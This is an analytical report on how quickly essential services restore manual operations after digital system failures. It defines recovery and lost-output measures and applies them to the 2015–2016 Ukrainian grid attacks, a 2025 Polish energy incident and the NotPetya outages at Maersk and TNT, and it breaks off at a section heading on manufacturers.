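# How long it takes to rebuild manual operations after critical digital systems fail

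## What a manual fallback is and how its recovery is timed

A manual fallback is a way of delivering a service by hand, paper, voice or local controls when the digital system that normally runs it is unavailable. Ports, pipelines, hospitals and airlines have all needed one since 2015, some after cyberattacks and others after ordinary faults. Their experience helps to show how long people take to get a service going again without its computers, how much they can deliver that way, and whether they can keep it up until the computers return. The same questions now apply to AI-dependent infrastructure, meaning any essential service that cannot keep its normal output if it loses the AI systems it uses.

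In a hypothetical example, a fuel depot's office computers fail at six one morning. The tanks are full, and the pumps and loading arms still work, but the clerks cannot see what each customer ordered, which drivers are cleared to load, or who has paid, so no fuel leaves that day. On the second day, the clerks telephone customers for their orders, write loading tickets by hand and send out a few trucks. By the fourth day, they have a routine that moves half the usual volume, and the volume stays at that level until the computers come back.

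### Why working equipment stands idle

The depot lost its information technology (IT), which handles data and business processes such as orders, invoices and records. It kept its operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says OT includes any programmable system that senses or changes something in the physical world, from refinery controllers to door locks. One common form is supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software that lets a control room monitor and operate distant equipment. A SCADA server checks pumps, valves or breakers at set intervals, every five seconds or every minute in NIST's examples, and sends new settings when operators want a change. Electricity grids, water networks, pipelines and railways use SCADA.

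Losing OT stops physical work. Losing IT can stop it too, because workers need to know what to move, for whom, and with what permission. OT once ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols, isolated from other systems. Operators have since rebuilt much of it with standard computers and connected it to their business networks, which NIST warns leaves it far less isolated from the outside world. An operator who finds an intruder in the office network may therefore shut down unaffected machinery as a precaution.

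Machinery can also depend on systems that are neither office software nor controllers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), published guidance in July with Australian and other partners on cutting vital OT off from other networks during a crisis. It covers "enabling systems" as well as the OT itself and advises operators to map the connections between their critical assets beforehand. An operator without such a map may find out what else a pump controller needs only after isolating it.

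If the OT itself fails, people can sometimes work the equipment directly, using what NIST lists as thermometers and pressure gauges that need no computer, valves that turn by hand, and physical breaker switches. NIST adds that operators may have to travel to a remote site to use them, and that people may respond more slowly than automatic controls. The travel matters a good deal for staffing because a large SCADA network can have hundreds of remote stations under one control room, and the few people on shift there cannot be at all of them.

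A safe shutdown brings equipment to a harmless state, whereas continued manual operation keeps delivering the service. For example, a relief valve that opens when pressure climbs too high protects the plant but supplies nothing to customers. NIST recommends that designers let a system step down gradually from full automation to an "emergency operation" in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. Many plants could shut down safely but could not run fully by hand. CISA's wider programme, CI Fortify, aims to keep services running. The American Hospital Association (2026), reporting the programme's launch in May 2026, described isolation as a way for essential services to continue in an emergency rather than shut down completely, with practice in moving to manual systems if isolation fails. For timing purposes, a plant that has shut down safely has a manual output of zero.

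### The output curve

Here is the depot's output, counting days from the moment of failure.

```
Day   Output as a share of a normal day
 0    ####################  100%  before the failure
 1                            0%
 2    ##                     10%  first manual output
 3    ######                 30%
 4    ##########             50%  manual output stops rising
 5    ##########             50%
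 6    ##########             50%
 7    ##########             50%
 8    ##########             50%
 9    ##########             50%
10    ##########             50%
11    ####################  100%  computers carry the normal load
```

The time to first manual output runs from the failure until the service delivers anything by manual means, which is about one day for the depot. The time to stable manual output runs from the failure until manual output levels off, which takes the depot three days. Its manual output level, the share of normal output it achieves by hand, is then 50%. The digital restoration time runs from the failure until the digital system carries the normal load again, which takes ten days.

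The curve does not show two further measures, endurance and backlog. Endurance is how long manual operation can continue before staff, supplies, safety or records give out. The depot's clerks were still coping when the computers returned, so we know only that their endurance was at least nine days. Most incidents have this limitation, because a quick digital repair ends the manual operation before anyone can tell how close it was to collapse. Backlog is the work that people postponed or recorded on paper during the failure and must do or enter afterwards. The Open Risk Manual's *Business Continuity Glossary* warns that clearing it can take considerable time. The depot's clerks shipped 3.9 normal days' worth of fuel on handwritten tickets, all of which somebody now has to type in, and up to 6.1 days' worth of deliveries are still outstanding.

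Engineers who study earthquakes and storms have drawn curves like this for two decades, usually calling them "resilience curves". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" instead, since the vertical axis normally shows performance. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes triangular curves, in which service drops and then climbs back, from trapezoidal ones, which have a plateau of sustained loss. The depot's curve also has a plateau, but it is halfway up because manual work had restored part of the service. The same paper notes that very few studies had examined these shapes in real events and that quantitative work usually relied on simulated scenarios. Anyone drawing curves for actual computer failures has to work from company statements, inquiries and staff recollections,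 which seldom give a figure for every day.

This is why a statement such as "recovered in ten days", a figure often attached to the shipping company Maersk after a 2017 cyberattack, cannot be compared with another until both specify what had recovered. It could mean that the first goods moved by hand on the tenth day, that the manual routine had settled by then, or that technicians had rebuilt the central servers while many users still had no working computer. It could also mean that the digital system was carrying the full load, or that the paper backlog was gone as well. Technical usage does not settle the matter. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, describes recovery time as the span from the lowest point of the curve to "full or partial restoration". On that definition, recovery time starts some time after the failure and can end before service is back to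 normal.

### Measuring what was lost

Durations alone say little about how much service customers went without. For that, add up each day's shortfall. If q is a day's output as a share of normal, then over an outage of D days

lost output = (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + … + (1 − q_D)

and the answer comes out in normal-days, the number of full days of ordinary output that never happened. The depot lost 1 on the first day, 0.9 on the second, 0.7 on the third and 0.5 on each of the seven days after that: 6.1 normal-days in all.

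Suppose a rival depot suffers the same failure and also gets its computers back after ten days. Its clerks practise with paper tickets twice a year and keep a printed list of customers and cleared drivers. They reach 50% of normal output on the first day and 90% on each of the other nine, so the rival loses 0.5 plus nine times 0.1, or 1.4 normal-days. The first depot lost more than four times as much, even though both took the same time to restore their computers.

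A depot can use the same sum to decide where to spend money. If the first depot's technicians had restored the computers two days sooner, it would have saved 1 normal-day. With printed forms and some practice, its clerks would have reached their 50% on the first morning instead of the fourth, which would have saved slightly more, 1.1 normal-days. The rival would save only 0.2 from repairing its computers two days sooner.

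The formula is a day-by-day version of one that earthquake engineers use. According to *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022), Bruneau and colleagues measured resilience as the cumulative degradation from the moment of disruption to full recovery, which is the area between the performance curve and its normal level. The 2022 paper measures the quality of the service delivered instead of the condition of the physical assets. That change is essential here because the depot's pumps were in perfect condition throughout.

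Normal output can vary from day to day, as it does on a hospital's Sundays or an airline's holiday weekends. The reference level for measuring losses should then vary too, as it can in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026). The sum also treats all lost output alike, though some of it can be made up later. A fuel depot can ship delayed fuel the following week, and if it runs at 110% for twenty days after restoration, it makes up two of its missing normal-days. An airline, however, cannot resell last Tuesday's empty seats. The sum also does not measure quality, so a hospital ward that treats its usual number of patients from paper charts shows no loss, even if its staff make more mistakes.

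### Where a service starts from

The two depots differ in what they had before the failure, and this difference probably affects the shape of the curve most.

Some services keep a manual fallback in practice, with forms, printed lists and people who have used them recently. Hospitals call their written instructions for working without electronic records "downtime procedures". A service with a practised fallback should start manual work within hours, and its output should level off early.

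The first depot had no procedure, but its clerks understood the business well enough to invent one in three days. This kind of improvisation depends on people who know what the software was doing for them, often because they once did the work themselves. When they retire, the firm loses that knowledge and may not notice, because its daily work does not require it.

Some work cannot be done by hand at useful scale, regardless of who is on shift. NIST says some processes need a speed, regularity and synchronisation that people may be unable to provide reliably, and the control loops it describes repeat on cycles as short as milliseconds. Complexity, by contrast, can make human operators necessary, and NIST gives air traffic control as an example. Volume is a more common obstacle than speed, since a clerk can route a parcel by hand but not a million of them. For a service that cannot work manually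 at scale, the curve stays near zero until the computers return, so its lost output in normal-days is close to its digital restoration time.

An organisation can be in all of these positions at once, for different tasks. A depot might easily load trucks using paper records, improvise its invoicing, and have no way to blend fuel without its controllers.

### The planners' vocabulary

Continuity planners have their own terms for some of this, which do not correspond exactly to the curve or to each other. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) defines maximum tolerable downtime as the total time the responsible official is willing to accept for the outage of a business process. The recovery time objective is the longest a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on that process becomes unacceptable. It normally has to be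 shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because people still need time to clear the backlog once the system is running again. Both terms are limits set in advance, whereas the measures on the curve describe what actually happened.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines "recovery time objective" differently, as the time allowed for resuming an activity "at a specified minimum acceptable capacity". The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary reproduces this definition. ISO calls that capacity the minimum business continuity objective, which is the closest official term to the manual output level. The glossary takes the latter ISO term from a 2021 vocabulary that ISO's *Security and resilience* (2025) has since replaced. If the first depot had set its minimum at 30%, it would have reached the ISO threshold on day three, while all its computers were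 still down. Under NIST's definition, which is based on the system's recovery, the recovery time would have been the full ten days.

Planners have said less about how long a manual fallback can be sustained. NIST's guide describes manual processing as typically acceptable only for short disruptions. It also records that federal agencies at the time had to have essential government functions running within 12 hours and sustain them for up to 30 days from an alternate site. That rule depends on the alternate site having working systems, so it doesn't help an organisation whose software has failed everywhere at once.

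"Reconstitution" is the term most likely to mislead, because in US continuity planning it means the return to normal, not the rebuilding of manual work. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), from the US emergency management agency FEMA, defines it as the process by which surviving or replacement staff "resume normal operations". The directive uses "recovery" for the prioritised steps that bring an organisation back to "operational stability", which a steady manual routine might satisfy. FEMA also has reconstitution start with damage assessment straight after the event and run in parallel with the emergency phases, so an agency could truthfully report on the first day that reconstitution was under way, even if its manual fallback was not yet working.

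## Ukraine's electricity distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate those substations from their control rooms.

Most of what outsiders know about the recovery comes from the companies themselves. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2016 alert from CISA, draws on a US government team's interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not examine the technical evidence independently. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) combines public sources with technical analysis by engineers at SANS, a security training institute. SANS published it with E-ISAC, the North American electricity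 industry's centre for sharing threat information.

### From blackout to hand switching

A distribution company takes electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid and delivers it to homes and businesses through substations. Circuit breakers in each substation connect or disconnect the lines, and operators normally work them from a control room using remote-control software called SCADA. At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors move on their own and open breakers. The attackers did the same at Prykarpattyaoblenergo and sent commands directly to the control system at Kyivoblenergo. All three attacks took place within half an hour. The US government later attributed them to Russian state hackers.

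Estimates of the number of substations lost vary. Kyivoblenergo alone reported losing 30. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 across all three companies and thought the true number was probably higher. Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at more than 50.

The attackers also sabotaged the tools the companies needed to reverse the damage. They wiped control-room computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. At the substations, they overwrote the firmware (the built-in software) of the serial-to-Ethernet converters, small boxes that translate network commands into signals the substation equipment can use. SANS and E-ISAC called this "blowing the bridges", because even a repaired control room could no longer send commands to the breakers. Sobczak and Behr reported in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid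 on high alert* (2016) that one critical control centre also lost its backup power at 6 p.m. and could not restart its systems.

Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo told its customers that everyone had power again by 6:56 p.m., about three hours and twenty minutes after the outage began. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published within weeks, gives a range of three to six hours for restoring power to all the affected areas.

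These times are for complete restoration. The first manual output came sooner, but the companies' statements do not show when the first substation came back. Even on the longest estimate, each affected customer was without power for a quarter of a day. Wikipedia's *2015 Ukraine power grid hack* puts the undelivered energy at up to 73 megawatt-hours, or 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption, which is about a third of a kilowatt-hour per affected customer.

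### Why closing the breakers was enough

The attackers had opened the breakers without damaging them, and a person could still operate each one from its local control. The attack was also confined to distribution, and the transmission grid upstream still carried power. A crew that closed a breaker could therefore re-energise the lines it fed without waiting for a power station to restart.

The SANS account explains that a distribution network keeps supplying power without SCADA until something changes its state, because a closed breaker stays closed. It also reports that many utilities have lost SCADA without any outage. This is the main difference from the fuel depot in the earlier example, where clerks had to write a ticket for every truck and never handled more than half the usual volume. Ukrainian crews did most of their manual work in one evening, and supply then returned to normal because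 the equipment didn't need continuous instructions. Manual mode also prevented the control room from operating the breakers, which was useful while the SCADA system was still infected.

Hand switching needs good communications because someone has to tell each crew which breaker to close and make sure nobody is working on the line. In principle, a dispatcher with a telephone and a network diagram can do this, but the attackers had also attacked the telephones. Idaho National Laboratory found that the call flood and the loss of backup power to the phone system seriously degraded the responders' ability to communicate. The crews still finished within six hours, so they either had other ways to talk or knew the network well enough to work with little direction.

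The crews probably had practice with outages. Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, and Sobczak and Behr describe two of the three affected areas as mostly rural and used to power cuts. Hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept backup generators. The weather was unusually mild for December, which made the outage less dangerous, but the recovery doesn't show how fast the same crews would have been in deep snow.

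### Two months without remote control

When CISA published its alert in late February 2016, all three companies were still running under what the agency called "constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory reports that over two months after the attack, staff were operating the substations manually because they could not operate the breakers remotely. Restoring the digital systems therefore took more than two months, although the power was back within a few hours. Staff kept up manual operations for at least as long, which falls within the weeks or months that operators should plan for under newer US guidance on isolating OT.

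To restore remote control, the companies had to replace the converters, which were beyond repair. SANS and E-ISAC advised other utilities to work out how many spares they would need for such devices, and suggested borrowing equipment from other companies. New hardware alone would not have been enough. Sobczak and Behr reported that the hardest-hit companies stayed in manual mode for months because they could not trust their networks. The attackers had used valid passwords and ordinary remote-access tools, which are harder to rule out than a virus that a scanner can recognise.

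CISA's alert gives no figures for the extra staff that manual operation required. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Staffing fifty substations this way would take roughly 210 people, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave. The companies may have needed far fewer if crews drove between sites, but each fault would then have taken longer to fix.

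That delay is the less visible drawback of running a grid without SCADA. An operator with SCADA sees a breaker trip almost at once and can often reroute power from a desk, but without it the company may learn of the fault from a customer's call and must then send someone to look. A single fault means a longer outage for one district, while a storm that causes twenty in a night could leave customers waiting as the same few crews repair them. The operator also has less warning that a line is close to overload. The SANS engineers praised the Ukrainian restoration but warned that running without an automated dispatch centre carries risks of this general kind.

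In January 2016, someone sent a new round of malicious emails to Ukrainian energy companies, this time posing as the national grid operator, Ukrenergo. Sobczak and Behr found no sign that the emails led to further outages. Nobody knows how the companies would have coped with a second attack on the same scale while their crews were still doing the control room's work by hand.

### Kyiv in 2016 and Poland in 2025

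A year later, attackers struck Ukraine's transmission grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, the Pivnichna substation outside Kyiv went down, cutting about one-fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that hour, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack*. Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the head of Ukrenergo, wrote in a post quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) that staff switched the equipment to manual, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and a quarter.

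This recovery was quicker than the one in 2015, but the crews had only one site to deal with. The attackers had also left more of the equipment intact. In 2015 they had destroyed equipment, but this time they deactivated the substation's remote terminal units, which link its breakers to the control room. Investigators quoted in C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) said this made restoration easier.

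The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which trip a breaker when they detect a fault, and that the blackout was only meant to prepare the way for a more damaging attack. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, crews hurrying to close breakers by hand might have put lines back into service with no protection against a fault. Fast manual restoration is only safe if the safety equipment still works, and crews may have no quick way to check that during an attack.

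On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged controllers at the grid connections of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The power stayed on and the farms kept generating, but the companies that run the local distribution grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. CERT Polska gave no date for the return of remote control in its August follow-up, so it remains unclear how long the loss lasted.

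Polish officials publicly disagreed about how serious the attack was. A minister quoted in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia* said the country had come "very close to a blackout". CERT Polska found that the attack did not affect the grid's stability, and that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have done so either. CERT Polska's finding is more reliable because it is based on an analysis of the capacity involved.

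The same attackers did stop some machinery at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they stopped the controllers at about 7 a.m. and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff began recovery work around 7:30, thinking a contractor had made a mistake. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

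In Poland, the wind and solar farms kept running on their own local equipment, and the heat and power plant recovered by using its backups to repair its digital controls quickly. Neither outcome depended on a manual fallback like the hand-operated breakers Ukraine used in 2015.

### Could a more automated grid do the same?

Ukraine's crews may have been able to fall back on hand controls because the grid was old and they had never moved far from using them. The SANS engineers raised this possibility within weeks of the attack and warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

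Ukraine's grid was only partly primitive. In their later analysis, SANS and E-ISAC said the three companies were attractive targets because their distribution systems were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. They also thought the same methods would work against infrastructure elsewhere, though the impact might differ. Phil Tonkin, a former protection manager at the British utility National Grid, argues in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that grids still have the same basic architecture of SCADA, dispatch centres and substations with remote access. Tonkin now works for Dragos, which sells security for such systems, but his description is not controversial.

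The Ukrainian method requires breakers that people can still operate on site and enough people who know how. It should therefore work on other grids if their owners kept both when they added remote control, which matters more than the age of the grid.

Restoring many sites by hand is a harder problem. If ten crews each need an hour to reach and restore one substation, they can finish fifty in five hours, roughly what the Ukrainian companies achieved together, but five hundred would take them more than two days. Newer grids are also adding sites faster than they add staff. The Polish wind and solar substations were typically unmanned, and according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026), such sites are numerous, spread over wide areas and built on tight budgets. If the attackers had disconnected the Polish farms as well as cutting their communications,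 someone would have had to visit each one.

Transmission is harder still to run by hand, because operators must not only open and close breakers but also keep a whole region within safe limits as demand, generation and the layout of the network change. *Bulk Electric System Monitoring and Control* (2016), from NATF, a forum of North American transmission companies, describes the energy management system as operators' main tool for taking in the "vast amounts of data" this requires. A crew at one substation can't see that data. The 2016 Kyiv attack hit a single transmission substation and control of the wider grid survived, so it did not test whether people could run a transmission system by hand.

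American utilities and regulators have studied how to run a grid without its digital control systems. FERC and NERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator and the body that sets North American grid reliability standards, examined how operators would restore the grid without SCADA or energy management systems, and looked separately at backup power, analytical support and training. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) considers the loss of both the main and backup control systems, and treats manual operation as a "spare tire". *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018), from Sandia National Laboratories, covers the extreme case of a grid with no communications. It concludes that changes to the system could preserve a moderate level of preparedness, at a higher cost. Ukraine's distributors already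 had hand controls and experienced crews when they were attacked, but a more automated utility may have to pay to bring these back.

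## Maersk after NotPetya, 2017

Eighteen months after the first attack on Ukraine's grid, malware aimed at Ukraine wrecked the computers of A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish group that owns the world's biggest container line. Its chairman later said that staff had rebuilt everything in ten days and meanwhile handled 80% of the usual volume manually. Other records, several of them Maersk's own, contradict the ten-day figure for most of the equipment he listed. Maersk did carry roughly 80% of its usual volume, but much of that cargo was not handled manually.

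NotPetya reached Maersk on 27 June 2017 through the automatic updates of MeDoc, an accounting program for filing Ukrainian tax returns. It encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but according to Supply Chain Dive the demand disguised a wiper, malware that destroys data, and researchers concluded that victims would not get theirs back. Its makers probably wanted damage more than money. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* reports that the CIA attributed it to hackers connected with Russian military intelligence. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, described the spread in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). Maersk had patched the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited, but the malware could also steal passwords, and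 an administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the MeDoc server the day before. NotPetya infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes.

### What stopped and what kept moving

Maersk reported in its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) that it kept full control of its ships throughout and that six of its nine businesses worked normally. The other three were Maersk Line, which runs the container ships, APM Terminals, which runs ports, and Damco, which arranges freight for customers. The malware disabled some of their systems, and Maersk shut down others as a precaution. Customers could not make new bookings or get quotes, and staff no longer knew what was in the containers or where to deliver them. As at the fuel depot, the heavy equipment worked, but people lacked the information to use it.

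Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors in August that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). In November, he said a number of terminals had stood still for three, four or five days, according to Maersk's *Q3 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). The later account is more credible because the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

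The new automated terminal in Rotterdam seems to have taken longest. Fortune reported on 3 July that the terminal would be able to hand over imported containers from that day. Deloitte, the consultancy that helped Maersk rebuild, says it took nine days to restart "the world's most automated terminal", which is presumably the same one. An automated terminal can't move containers until its software is running again, whereas human crane drivers can move some on shouted instructions.

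Maersk had no plan for losing all its IT at once, so its staff improvised with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes to get goods from ship to shore. The office telephones ran over the same network and had also failed, so people used their own mobiles. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, said in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that WhatsApp groups formed within minutes. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), he said that employees built the groups around the way they already worked and that the company gave priority to temperature-controlled cargo. In slides for investors, Maersk (2017) mentioned "a large number of manual work-arounds" but did not say how much cargo each one moved.

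The improvisation also depended on outside help. Banks said in his 2019 talk that Maersk moved goods through ports for four weeks without customs clearance, because the authorities knew about the attack and agreed to accept the paperwork afterwards. If they had refused, many containers would have stayed on the quay however well the staff coped. Maersk then had four weeks of declarations to file, a backlog that does not appear in volume figures.

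Banks added that 95% of containers still arrived on time. That figure is hard to reconcile with Maersk Line's chief operating officer telling investors in November 2017 that the attack had significantly hampered operations and that the company was still working to restore its reliability.

### How the systems came back

Maersk was taking bookings again within days, but restoring some computers took a month. The later dates in this timeline come mostly from *Maersk's Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2019), which covers another talk by Banks. They are approximate because he counted in days and weeks from the attack.

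| Date in 2017 | Days after the attack | What had returned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | 2 | Bookings from customers with existing accounts | Maersk |
| 30 June | 3 | Online bookings | Fortune |
| 2 July | 5 | Some operations at every terminal | Fortune |
| 3 July | 6 | Key applications | Fortune |
| About 6 July | 9 | The directory of users and machines, and 2,000 laptops | Infosecurity Magazine |
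| About 11 July | 14 | All global applications | Infosecurity Magazine |
| About 11 July | 14 | Normal business volumes | Los Angeles Times |
| About 25 July | 28 | All laptops | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 16 August | 50 | All "recoverable" applications | Maersk |

Customers could book again a week before the directory was restored, possibly because NotPetya attacked only Windows. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025), Banks said that the mainframes and Linux servers escaped infection, so some central systems may have needed only a safe connection.

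The best single figure for Maersk's digital restoration time is about two weeks, by which time its global applications were running and volumes were back to normal. But Maersk could not take its normal part in the spot market, where customers buy space at the day's price, until some time in August. Banks put full recovery at three months.

### The chairman's ten days

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the well-known account of the company's recovery at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes him as saying that the company installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications "in a heroic effort over 10 days", during which it had no IT.

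Snabe's claim that Maersk rebuilt 45,000 PCs in ten days is the easiest to check. The total is believable, since Banks counted 49,000 destroyed laptops. But Banks also said that Maersk had built only 2,000 by the ninth day and needed four weeks for the rest. To meet Snabe's timeline, technicians would have had to build the other 43,000 on the tenth day. Deloitte also gives a longer period, with more than 60,000 laptop builds in five weeks.

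Snabe's figure of 4,000 servers has a similar problem. It is close to Banks's estimate that NotPetya destroyed about 3,500 of Maersk's 6,200 servers. But Deloitte's team, which checked the security of all the new server builds, got through just over 1,200 in ten days. If those were the first ten days, Maersk had less than a third of Snabe's 4,000 servers ready by the end of them. The rest probably followed over the next few weeks.

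Snabe's application count does not match the other figures. On 3 July 2017, Maersk referred to 1,500 applications and said it expected all of them to work within a week. Banks later counted 1,200, of which about 1,000 were destroyed. Snabe may have counted separate installations of the same program or misremembered. The closest support for his timing is the July forecast, which implied completion by about day thirteen and agrees with Banks's figure of two weeks for the global applications.

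Maersk had bookings back on the second or third day and key applications on the sixth, so it was not without IT for ten days. The directory did take about that long to restore, nine days according to both Powell and Banks. A chairman who heard that "the network" was back after nine or ten days could easily have taken that as the time for the whole rebuild. The ten-day figure is therefore evidence of how long the core of the network took, while the three large totals describe a job that took at least a month.

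Snabe also overstated the size of Maersk's ships when he asked his audience to imagine one with 10,000 to 20,000 containers entering port every 15 minutes. Maersk Line's 646 ships had room for 3.4 million standard twenty-foot containers that summer, an average of about 5,300 each.

### Did people move 80% by hand?

The drop in volume has better support. Skou estimated that Maersk Line lost 70,000 forty-foot containers to other carriers in the first two weeks of July, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact*. The line had carried 2.7 million in the previous quarter, or about 415,000 in an average fortnight, so it lost about 17% of its normal volume and kept 83%. The loss equals about 2.4 normal-days of output, the measure used for the fuel depot.

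The quarterly accounts are also consistent with this. In Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017), Skou blamed the recovery from the attack for a 2.5% fall in Maersk Line's volumes compared with a year earlier. A 20% drop for ten days would remove two days of normal volume, or 2.2% of a 92-day quarter. A 40% drop for five days or a complete stop for two would have the same effect, so the quarterly total is not enough to tell which happened.

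The size of the shortfall also depends on what Maersk would have carried without the attack. Skou told investors that volumes would have been flat, which implies a shortfall of 70,000 containers. If Maersk Line had kept pace with the world market, which grew 5% that quarter, the shortfall would have been about 200,000. Skou attributed the difference to the company's own poor performance, though he admitted that its effect was hard to separate from that of the attack.

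Snabe's claim is weakest where it says the work was done manually. Skou's estimate covers two weeks in which Maersk was already taking online bookings and, from 3 July, reopening its main applications. It leaves out the last days of June, when the disruption was worst and several terminals handled nothing. Ships already at sea on 27 June also carried their cargo onwards whether or not the booking system worked. Maersk therefore kept 83% of its normal cargo through a mixture of manual work, partly restored systems and ships already under way. The share it could have handled manually was probably lower, but nobody has published the daily terminal counts needed to check.

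APM Terminals' quarterly volume can't be used to measure how long recovery took. It rose 6.5%, and a container that waits four days on the quay is still counted in the same quarter.

### The surviving directory

Maersk's recovery depended on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that lists the users and machines on a Windows network and controls what each can access. Without it, employees cannot log on to the company's systems, even with a newly built laptop. Maersk kept copies on servers called domain controllers in offices around the world, about 150 of them according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. Those copies protected Maersk against the failure of any one office, but NotPetya destroyed them together, along with the online backups.

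One copy survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, but Powell and Banks, who ran the recovery, both say it was in Lagos, Nigeria. According to Banks, the power had been off for 48 hours. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet picked up the administrator and the drive.

Powell has said that the Lagos copy was the only reason Maersk could recover, while Banks estimates that it saved up to four weeks. Banks's view is probably more accurate, because the company still had backups of data from its uninfected systems, although the index to them was on an infected server. Technicians could in principle have recreated the directory's accounts by hand for a workforce of tens of thousands.

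Restoring the directory took nine days even with the copy, so four more weeks would have meant about 37 days. Maersk would then have been working largely by hand well into August, and how long it could keep going would have depended on port authorities and customers. The authorities had agreed to wait for customs papers, but perhaps not for that long, and customers were already sending cargo with competitors in the first two weeks. Powell mentioned a European clothing retailer that relied on Maersk for nearly all its shipments and risked running out of stock.

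### What it cost

Maersk first estimated the cost at $200–300 million, then narrowed this to $250–300 million in November, a figure it repeated in its annual magazine (Maersk, 2018). Most of the damage was at Maersk Line in the third quarter. At the second quarter's average freight rate of $2,086 a container, the 70,000 lost containers would have brought in about $146 million, roughly half the total. The rest came from rebuilding IT and from extra work, including hiring additional ships to move delayed cargo. Maersk Line made $211 million in the third quarter, and Skou said it would have made $450–500 million without the attack.

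Banks has since given higher figures. In 2019 the figure was $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 it was $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Maersk's published figure is safer to use because the company gave it to investors alongside its accounts, but it may leave out later spending on security.

### TNT Express

Maersk was lucky to have a surviving directory and its customs arrangement. TNT Express, a parcel and freight company that used the same Ukrainian tax software, recovered more slowly. Its owner, FedEx (2017), reported on 17 July, twenty days after the attack, that every TNT depot was open but that staff were still doing a significant portion of operations and customer service manually. Customers faced widespread delays to deliveries and invoices. FedEx could not say when TNT would return to normal, and thought it reasonably possible that some critical business data was permanently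 lost.

In its first statement, FedEx described TNT's domestic and regional services as largely operational but slowed, while some of Maersk's terminals were shut. TNT then struggled to return to normal service. By September, FedEx had restored substantially all of TNT's critical operational systems, but TNT's volume, revenue and profit were still below their earlier levels. Maersk's volumes had recovered in about two weeks, by Skou's account.

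International parcels took the longest, which FedEx blamed on the complexity of TNT's clearance systems and business processes. A container line can ask a port authority to let a shipload through and accept the forms later, but a parcel company has a separate sender, address and customs entry for each small item. It also has less time, because express customers will notice a two-day delay that would matter little on a five-week container voyage. TNT's customers could also switch easily, and FedEx was offering them its own express service.

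## Three manufacturers: Norsk Hydro, Jaguar Land Rover and Asahi

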